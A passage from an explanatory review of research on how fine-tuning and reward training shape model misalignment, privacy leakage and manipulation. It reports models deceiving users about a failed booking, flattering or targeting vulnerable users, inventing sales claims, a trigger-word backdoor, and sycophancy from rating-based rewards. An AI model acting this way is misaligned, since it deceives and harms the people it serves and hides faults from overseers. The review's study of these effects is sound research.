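The evil answers had such wide effects partly because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

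In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Models trained on the correct answers didn't do this. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones.

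To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. In ordinary web text, the most important one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

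The proposed explanation starts in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad car advice then rewards whatever makes that advice more likely, and one quick way to do this is to imitate someone who gives bad advice about everything. The formula for mixed sources roughly describes this if characters replace sources. If training raises the probability of a malicious character for every prompt, not just those about cars, then the model's answer to a question about money changes too.

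In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a model already has a persona subspace linked to misalignment before it is fine-tuned on bad examples. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical passages, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to a model that had never seen the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

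This is good evidence for the persona explanation, though it comes from one model. But the blocking also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so a developer who used it on a sales archive might end up with a model that hadn't learned to sell. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the one trained on the same code presented as teaching material, so the effect of apparent intent may not hold for every model.

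### Ordinary human mistakes did much less

All these bad examples came from language models that researchers had told to be wrong. Private correspondence comes from people, who are wrong less consistently and for more varied reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o on text that people had written naturally. It included insecure code from real projects, poor answers to math problems, and a collection of flawed questions and answers, with better examples of each for comparison.

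Some models gave misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps of training, but these models were also becoming incoherent. Once Wang and colleagues excluded the incoherent ones, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. One answer that counted as misaligned advised a user with a trespassing neighbor to urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance", which is bad advice but much less serious than suggesting a bank robbery.

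Other results suggest that the content of the human text wasn't the main cause. The flawed datasets caused only slightly and inconsistently more misalignment than the good ones, and the toxic persona feature was mostly inactive. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, often with changes that were hard to spot, models trained on the new versions were more coherent and less misaligned. Forcing a model to imitate human writing is probably disruptive because the writing differs from what the model would have written itself.

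Wang and colleagues found one important exception when they repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human text as much as tripled the rate, and this time the answers were coherent. The new misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, so the training amplified an existing fault rather than making the model broadly misaligned.

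### What this implies for a real mailbox

An ordinary company's email resembles the human-written datasets more than the synthetic ones. Most of it is harmless, and the lies are scattered among routine messages. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. (The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, and research on deliberately poisoned data suggests that much smaller shares can sometimes change behavior.) Fine-tuning on such an archive is therefore unlikely to make a well-trained model broadly malicious. More plausibly, the model would become pushier in sales emails, and tests for emergent misalignment, which use questions about things like ruling the world, could easily miss that change.

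Training a model on false deadlines may be especially unlikely to bring out a malicious character, because they look the same as real ones. A model that knows some medicine can tell that health advice is wrong, and so that its author is careless or cruel. But it could take a million emails with invented deadlines to be the work of organized salespeople whose deadlines are real.

If the archive also contains the salesperson's admission to a colleague, the text points to a dishonest author, and the persona explanation predicts a broader effect. If that prediction is correct, a developer could reduce the risk of broad misalignment by removing a few thousand candid Slack messages, though the model would still learn from the emails to use false deadlines. Nobody appears to have tried this.

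OpenAI's human datasets also contained more mistakes than deliberate schemes. None recorded people deceiving customers for money, and Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human text might still cause true emergent misalignment. A buyer of bankrupt companies' data could end up with the mailbox of a failed software startup or the archive of a fraudulent investment firm. The archive would be a much harsher test, because most of its calls and emails serve the fraud.

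## Personal and customer-service conversations and the handling of private information

A model can become careless with personal information without becoming malicious or reciting its training data. For example, an assistant might read about a flight attendant's chemotherapy in her mailbox and then tell her colleague, misjudging who should know. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that training text can cause this kind of mistake. After fine-tuning on ordinary-looking text, including emotional conversations and customer support, models were much more likely to approve of sharing private information where it didn't belong.

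### Two tests of who should know

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 scenarios drawn from US privacy law, research on vulnerable groups and ideas from crowdworkers. Each scenario specifies the type of information, its subject, sender and recipient, and how it is sent. In one, John asks an AI agent to email his manager, and the agent finds a lunch with a recruiter in John's calendar. GPT-4 turned each scenario into a short story and a log of the agent's steps that ends just before the agent sends anything. The stories avoid words like "confidential", so a model has to infer that details such as the lunch are sensitive.

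A researcher can have the model write John's email and check it for leaks, or ask the model whether mentioning the lunch would be acceptable. Shao and colleagues did both. The prompt that Goel and colleagues print uses only the second method. It requires a yes-or-no answer, and the correct answer is "No" in all 493 scenarios.

The other test, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), uses ten invented people, each with an average of 147 remembered details and about 45 messages to write. One of them, Douglas Perry, earns $72,000 a year and has mild high blood pressure. His financial adviser needs to know about the income but not the blood pressure, and his doctor needs the reverse. The original scoring counts both the inappropriate details a model reveals and the necessary ones it includes, since a model that revealed nothing would protect privacy but be useless. Models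 did poorly even without extra training. Over five attempts at each message, GPT-5 revealed 25% of the sensitive details at least once where they didn't belong and included only 57% of the necessary ones.

Goel and colleagues used 100 of these tasks, and report only whether the model kept inappropriate details out. Their main measure for both tests is the relative change in accuracy:

(accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy before) ÷ accuracy before.

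A drop from 96% to 72% and a drop from 60% to 45% both count as a loss of 25%.

### Assistants that don't ask first

To test whether eagerness to help could cause the problem, Goel and colleagues made two training sets from the same 3,000 office requests. In one set, the assistant is proactive and uses whatever emails and files it can reach. In the other, it asks before looking beyond the request. When a user wants a reminder of their last appointment, for example, both assistants give the doctor's name and the date, but the proactive one adds that the visit was about back pain and that it has found some articles on the subject.

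The proactive models lost an average of 70.2% on PrivacyLens, and about 15% on CIMemories. Goel and colleagues report a loss of under 1.5% for the cautious models, but the detailed results in their appendix don't match that figure. The table shows the share of PrivacyLens questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Before | After proactive examples | After cautious examples |
|---|---|---|---|
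| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 12% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 25% | 62% |

Three of the six cautious models lost between 14% and 17%. The proactive versions of the same models did far worse, so the main contrast holds, but even careful replies seem to weaken some models' privacy judgment.

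"Benign" is a generous description of Goel and colleagues' proactive examples, because their instructions for generating them asked for a reply that was "seemingly helpful but crosses boundaries", along with a note on which privacy norm it violated. The models therefore learned to overstep from examples that did so. The result is still interesting because the behavior carried over from training on only office tasks to PrivacyLens, which draws on rules about health, education and banking.

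The lowest scores are below chance, although Goel and colleagues describe them as near random. Guessing would get about half the questions right, whereas a model that scores 2% is answering "Yes" almost every time. It may no longer recognize what is private, or it may have learned to agree by default. PrivacyLens can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no scenario in which "Yes" is right, such as one about forwarding the flight attendant's email to the leave office.

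CIMemories is better evidence of carelessness, because there the model writes a whole message. In one task, Sharon, a health worker, wants to ask her team leader for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 mentions changes in her work schedule. The proactive version brings up her "licensing situation", and the memories stored about her include a suspended license. When Goel and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's leaks, 74% mainly involved stored identifiers that the task didn't need, most often a home address, which is a milder failure than the word "collapse" suggests. The other 26% gave a suitable recipient too much medical or legal detail.

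### Emotional conversations and customer support

The experiments closest to private correspondence used two existing sets of conversations. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, EmpatheticDialogues, to teach chatbots sympathy. In a typical exchange, one person describes feeling claustrophobic on a crowded train and the other sympathizes. *TWEETSUMM* (Feigenblat, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2021) introduced the second, TweetSumm, which contains exchanges between customers and companies' support staff and was assembled for research on summarizing.

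Goel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini for one pass on 3,000 examples from each source. They also trained on variants with added user details and on a set of computer programs. The table shows the relative loss on PrivacyLens.

| Training text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
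| The same, with demographic and financial details added | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support (TweetSumm) | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Programs with added debugging output | 20.2% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on the emotional conversations, GPT-4o-mini answered about 64% of the questions correctly, down from about 84%, or roughly 100 more wrong answers. Fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered accuracy by only about 1.7%, so further training doesn't have to cause a large loss.

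The added details were invented profiles, such as that of a 67-year-old nurse in Milwaukee who has paid off his mortgage. The replies in the training set never misused these details. Losses still tended to be larger when the profiles were present, although adding financial details to the demographic ones made GPT-4o-mini's loss smaller. If the effect is real, it matters for mailboxes, where every message is surrounded by facts about the people involved.

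The debugging result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Goel and colleagues had a model rewrite programs to print the value of nearly every variable, and training on these programs did about as much damage as training on customer support. They suggest that a model learns to treat everything it can see as fit to share. However, they don't report training on the same programs without the extra printing, so ordinary code might have had the same effect.

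The models trained on conversations showed no large decline on other tests. Their scores on AgentHarm, which checks whether an agent will carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a test of common-sense reasoning held steady or improved. The AgentHarm scores are a little surprising, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe harmless fine-tuning as a known way to remove a model's safety training. They also count against the idea that the models had simply become agreeable, though a model could say "Yes" to a mild question more readily and still refuse a malicious task.

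All the losses in the second table come from the yes-or-no question, and Shao and colleagues found that models' answers to such questions are only loosely related to their behavior. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of their questions about the agent logs correctly, yet leaked the information in 26% of the messages it wrote. Llama 3 8B answered only 31% correctly and leaked in 21%, the lowest rate of the nine models tested, though it was also among the less helpful. In Goel and colleagues' version of the test, Llama 3 8B started at 72%, so the details of the question also seem to matter a great deal. A model that loses 24% on the questions might leak much more in its emails, or hardly any more.

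The writing style is another possible cause. OpenAI's experiments with flawed human answers suggested that imitating ordinary human writing disrupts a model regardless of its topic, and EmpatheticDialogues is full of remarks like "Diets always suck honestly". The mathematics run doesn't rule this out, because it involves no conversation. Casual chat about films or the weather would have been a better control.

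### None of the conversations were private

Feigenblat and colleagues rebuilt TweetSumm's 1,100 dialogues from public tweets. Goel and colleagues drew 3,000 training examples from TweetSumm but don't explain how. Rashkin and colleagues paid 810 US crowdworkers to produce 24,850 conversations and released them publicly. Each worker picked an emotion, described a time they had felt it, and chatted about that experience with another worker.

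Rashkin and colleagues wanted conversations closer to private talk than to social media, citing research showing that people share more intense and more negative emotions through private channels. EmpatheticDialogues therefore imitates one feature of private conversation, but its writers were strangers doing a paid task, with no shared history and nothing to lose if the text became public.

The losses therefore can't be due to the text having been private. They seem to depend on what the replies do, such as taking a warm interest in someone's life or using all the information in view. A developer who avoided private data by fine-tuning a support chatbot on public tweets could still end up with a model that judges privacy badly.

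Training on private support logs might harm a model's handling of private information more than training on public ones, or less. In public, support agents often ask customers to continue by direct message, and one TweetSumm agent tells a customer not to post personal or account information. Models trained on TweetSumm still got worse at handling private information. The private messages would contain the account number and perhaps the reason the customer missed a payment. But they might also contain a clear example of contextual privacy, in which the agent won't discuss an account until the customer proves who they are.

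The public and private halves of these conversations are unusually well matched because the customer, the agent and the problem are the same in both. Researchers with access to a company's direct messages could train one copy of a model on the public halves and another on the private halves, trimmed to the same length, and then compare how the two models handle a new customer's details, though nobody appears to have done so.

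### Where the judgment sits in the model

Goel and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B before and after training it on the proactive examples. They used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped at each of its 32 successive layers. Across 50 PrivacyLens scenarios, the original model favored neither answer in the early layers and moved strongly toward the privacy-preserving one near the end. The retrained model stayed close to neutral through most layers and then favored the answer that leaked private information.

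They also computed a privacy direction for each layer, pointing from leaky responses toward privacy-preserving ones, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for character traits. They then compared each direction before and after training, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). A similar direction for common-sense reasoning barely changed. For the privacy direction, similarity fell from about layer 25 onward and reached −0.75 in the last layer. Goel and colleagues conclude that privacy judgment is located in the late layers and is more fragile than general reasoning.

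The conclusion may be right, but the safe answer was always "No", so a direction for privacy is hard to tell apart from a direction for refusing. The model examined had also lost 66% of its accuracy after the proactive examples, and the smaller losses from emotional conversations could have a different cause.

Two further experiments suggest that the models had learned a habit. In one, the assistant in the training examples was proactive only when the request began with a trigger word. The trained models approved more leaks with the word but behaved normally without it, so someone who tampered with a training set could hide the fault from ordinary tests. In the other, Goel and colleagues skipped the training and put up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt, which had no significant effect. An assistant that only reads a careless office's email may therefore be less likely to pick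 up this habit than one trained on it.

### Removing or diluting the risky examples

The privacy direction also gives a way to score individual training examples. The score is

*s* = *h* · *v*,

where *h* is the model's activations for a conversation and *v* is the privacy direction. A large negative score means that the activations point away from the privacy-preserving side. Conversations in which someone describes their feelings and the other person sympathizes tended to score lowest. The claustrophobic commuter scored −4.4, while a brisk exchange about icons on a watch scored −0.7.

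One of the lowest published scores, −4.1, is for a complaint about misdelivered parcels in which the agent tells the customer not to post personal information. A score that marks this conversation as a privacy risk may reflect frustration or sympathy more than carelessness.

Goel and colleagues still reduced the loss by removing the worst-scoring 10% of the EmpatheticDialogues examples and training again. It fell from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, so a tenth of the data seems to account for around 40% of the damage. They didn't compare this with removing a random tenth, which would show how much of the improvement was chance or came from having less training data. The 50 scenarios used to derive the privacy direction also came from PrivacyLens, the test that measured the improvement.

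Such a filter seems unlikely to work outside PrivacyLens. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), researchers steered models along a single privacy direction and tested them on a different benchmark. Leakage rose from 24% to 47% in Llama 3.1 and from 24% to 59% in Llama 2. Using a separate direction for each element of a situation, such as the recipient, reduced leakage in most models.

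The filter would also have a drawback for a company training on its own support logs. It would likely remove the conversations where staff were kind to upset customers, and those may be why the company wanted to use the logs.

The other remedy was to mix cautious examples into the proactive set. GPT-4o-mini lost 98% on PrivacyLens with no cautious examples, 82% when they made up a quarter of the set, and 65% when they made up half. A developer therefore can't count on cautious examples to cancel out an equal number of proactive ones.

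### Later work on privacy after training

*Privacy Collapse* appears to have no independent replication, and related results are mixed. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA-2 models for particular tasks sometimes made them more likely to repeat personal data from earlier in a conversation and sometimes less. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own output, with no new private records, made memorized facts easier to extract.

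Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, observed what models send instead of asking them about privacy. They gave 15 AI agents access to a simulated user's calendar, messages, shopping list and other apps, and set them 117 everyday tasks. In a typical task, the agent has to send a colleague the office supplies from a list that also includes personal items. Each task specifies what the message must include and what it must leave out, so an agent can't do well by refusing or by sending everything.

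On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of the tasks. This figure overstates the everyday risk, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that caused leaks. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81% of the tasks and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 97% and leaked in 98%. Three simple interventions cut the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points and improved task completion.

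These results weaken the claim in *Privacy Collapse* that helpfulness and privacy are in structural tension. Some training may well push a model toward oversharing, but a model can be both useful and discreet. The results don't show which training text explains the agents' different behavior, since the agents differ in many other ways. Running the same tasks before and after fine-tuning on support logs would be a much more convincing test than the yes-or-no question.

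Goel and colleagues tested only training by imitation, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning on harmless tasks could do similar damage. Other researchers use rewards and preferences to improve contextual privacy. *PrivAct* (2026) describes preference training meant to build contextual privacy into a model's own behavior, instead of relying on an outside check of what the model writes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, uses reinforcement learning to shape how a model reasons about disclosure. It says the field needs richer and more varied human-labeled examples of appropriate and inappropriate sharing. Private correspondence could supply examples, but people would still have to judge each message, since an email archive records that somebody passed on a colleague's diagnosis without recording whether they should have.

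## Training models to win sales, approval or agreement

Companies often know whether an email worked, even though email archives seldom record whether it was appropriate. Sales databases show which customers bought, and support systems show which complaints staff closed. Manipulative models may therefore manipulate because training rewards these results, rather than because they imitate manipulative messages.

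### How a reward can pick out a rare tactic

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, so that it doesn't sacrifice everything else to the score. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* would be

*P*_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ *P*_old(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r* / β),

where *r* is the reward for the reply and β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as updating the original model on evidence, with the reward as the evidence.

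In the earlier invented example, a model trained without private email manipulated in 0.5% of sales follow-ups, and one trained with it manipulated in 3.2%. Suppose a developer rewards both models for sales, and a false deadline earns extra reward equal to five times β. That would multiply the odds of a false deadline by about 148, so the first model would manipulate in 43% of follow-ups and the second in 83%. If the extra reward were ten times β, both would manipulate in more than 99% of follow-ups.

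So both explanations can be true. A moderate reward could turn a small difference caused by private text into a large one, while a strong reward would make it almost disappear.

The formula ignores whether the model ever produces a good reply in training, where only replies it produces can be rewarded. A tactic with a probability of 0.5% will appear about five times in 1,000 replies, but one with a probability of one in a million probably won't appear. Private text could therefore matter by making a tactic common enough to appear in training and be rewarded.

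A reward may also favor crude tactics. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2026) examines why reward-based training can outperform direct imitation on the same preference data. The best-supported explanation is that judging a reply is often easier than writing one, so training can first learn a simple rule for judging replies and then search only for replies that score well under it. In sales, "customers respond to deadlines" is a much simpler rule to learn than how to explain a product well.

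Meta saw a mostly harmless version of this in its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji from users. Only about 0.1% of replies got one, often at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When the researchers gave this reward a large weight, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. It had presumably learned the word from ordinary polite text, and training on the reward led it to use the word at the wrong time.

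### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The clearest evidence that rewards can produce manipulation comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests, and trained it to please simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

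- A user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and wants encouragement to continue.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.
- A user asks about politics in a way that gives away their own views.

Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model to write more like it did in the highest-rated ones and less like it did in the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

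Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner, although the booking tool had returned an error and an instruction not to give false information.

At this stage the model was learning from its own replies, so it can't have been copying anybody's manipulative emails. It must already have been able to write manipulative replies, presumably from pretraining, but the ratings made them common.

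Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. In the conversations about personal problems, the model could read notes on each user's history and character. When 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the notes and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

In one comparison, a chef called Mateo said his anger was driving away his staff and hurting his marriage. The model praised his honesty and offered to help him find the cause of his anger when the notes described him as independent. When they described him as gullible, it told him his family and staff were weak and he should assert his dominance.

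An assistant with access to someone's correspondence would have far more detail than these notes contain, and it could learn whom to manipulate by reading those messages, even if it was never trained on them.

### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was.

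The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, and in the booking conversations it stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to avoid admitting the error by talking people out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but had mentioned a worry about subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first.

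A developer who deletes the obvious lies from a sales archive and then rewards the model for sales could have the same problem. Filtering would remove the tactics the developer had identified, but the reward would still reinforce any others that produced sales.

The standard tests often missed the harm even without these remedies. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

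All of these experiments were simulated, under conditions that rewarded manipulation. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took the risky option always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their results matter as long as some real users reward bad advice. The experiments are good evidence that a reward can teach a model to manipulate users and to target that manipulation, but they don't show how often real ratings would do so.

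### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a reward closer to the one a sales team would choose. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each commented on both and chose one.

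The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the original model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
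|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original model didn't say what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, the model said it was silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

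The study's best-known figures are relative increases, such as 14% more deceptive marketing with 6.3% more sales, though those two numbers come from different training methods. In absolute terms, the number of misleading sales pitches rose very little. Across 1,024 products, Qwen went from about 9 to 13 and Llama from about 23 to 27. Qwen also gained almost no sales. Deception rose sharply only in Qwen's social media posts, where it nearly tripled, while the same training made Llama's posts more accurate.

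El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. On average across models and methods, misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% and populism by 19% in relative terms. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Rewarding popularity therefore seems to increase some kinds of deception, depending on the model and on what the audience likes.

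Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the gain in appeal carried over to humans, but it does not show that the misleading claims caused it.

### Copying persuasive conversations or choosing persuasive replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reward as ways to make language models more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with models that were trying to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after.

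For the imitation route, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. For the reward route, they trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also tested the two routes together and found that neither much changed the other's effect.

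| Route | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Copying successful conversations made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive, while choosing replies by their predicted effect made them more persuasive but less accurate. At first glance, these results favor the reward explanation.

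But the reward model only selected which replies the chatbot sent and did not change the chatbot's weights. Training on the same reward might have a larger or different effect. The imitated conversations also came from chatbots, and some of those were probably more accurate than the models that copied them, which could explain the gain in accuracy. Training on emails by salespeople under pressure might not produce the same gain.

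The chatbots may have become less accurate without learning to deceive. The most persuasive ones filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it didn't become more persuasive, which they take as some evidence that the errors were a by-product. Even if they were, a voter who believes a wrong statistic has been misled.

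Giving the models personal details, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. This is mild evidence against the idea that private text is valuable because it shows how to tailor a message, although a survey participant's details are very different from the history two colleagues share after years together.

The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which differed only in OpenAI's own post-training. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. This drop in accuracy was much larger than the one the reward model caused, but OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed, so the comparison can't show whether imitation or reward was responsible.

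### When the archive records who bought

A developer who buys an archive of real sales emails with sales records attached would probably not want a model to copy the emails that failed. The obvious step is to fine-tune the model to imitate only the emails that led to a sale. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of selection is already a form of reinforcement learning, in which emails that led to a sale get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

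Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of emails contain a false deadline. Those emails lead to a sale 6% of the time and the others 3% of the time. Among the emails that led to a sale, the share with a false deadline is

(0.05 × 6%) ÷ (0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 3%) = 9.5%.

Training a model only on the successful emails would therefore expose it to false deadlines almost twice as often as training it on the whole archive. If the company then used the model to write new emails, kept the successful ones and trained again, the share of kept emails with false deadlines would rise to 17% after the second selection and 46% after the fourth. An old archive allows only the first selection, because nobody knows how its customers would have answered a new email.

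Imitation may have done so little in the political study partly because Hackenburg and colleagues selected successful conversations only once, and people change their answers for many reasons besides a good argument. Williams and colleagues selected conversations repeatedly. In their early experiments, they trained only on the highest-rated ones, and the model still became manipulative, though more slowly and less reliably than when they also used the low-rated ones.

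Training on outcome records can also reinforce a tactic that doesn't work. Salespeople might set deadlines only for customers who are about to buy anyway, so successful emails would contain more deadlines even if the deadlines had no effect. A complaint may be marked "resolved" because the customer gave up, and a customer may be marked "retained" because the agent made it hard to cancel. A model trained on these labels could learn to wear people down and would score well for doing so.

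Meta has used a similar method on public text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took pairs of old Facebook ads that differed only in wording and trained a reward model to prefer the ad that more people had clicked on. They then used the reward model to train a model that suggests ad text. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had this model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained only to imitate curated ads.

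The analysis mainly covers clicks, views and the number of ads, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions became more misleading. But it does show that reward training on outcome records can improve results at commercial scale, and Jiang and colleagues suggest extending the method to customer-support agents. Such records also exist outside private correspondence, so a fair comparison between private emails and public ads would have to give outcome labels to both or neither.

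### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar failure has already occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

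The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks didn't prevent the release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. In effect, OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked.

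*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic. If people's ratings favor agreement, a reward model that learns those ratings correctly will favor it too, and optimizing a language model against that reward model will amplify that preference. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, but the researchers also found amplification in the predicted direction in their experiments.

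The ratings came from people's private conversations with ChatGPT, so private text can change a model without the model copying anything a user wrote. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the model's behavior, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI hasn't published a test of each change by itself. Most of the behavior OpenAI described was closer to flattery than to deliberate exploitation, though urging upset people to act on impulse comes close to manipulation.

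### Telling the two causes apart

Rewards can make a model manipulative without any manipulative letters in that stage of training, as the simulated users showed. That doesn't rule out an effect from the letters. To measure both, researchers could take copies of one model and train them in four ways:

1. Imitate a random selection of sales emails.
2. Imitate the same number of emails, all of which led to a sale.
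3. Write replies to the same customers and earn a reward for each simulated sale, without training on the salespeople's emails.
4. Do the same as the third copy, but with a random reward.

If the first copy becomes more manipulative than the original model, imitation is enough to cause the change. If only the second does, the selection matters. The third copy shows the effect of a reward alone, and the fourth shows whether the change is just a side effect of more training. El and Zou's experiment had no such control, since it compared the trained models only with the original and with each other.

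Researchers would then repeat the whole experiment with matched public advertisements in place of the emails, and add a round of reward training for the copies that had imitated text. If *m* is again the share of ordinary tasks in which a model manipulates, the extra effect of combining private text with a reward is

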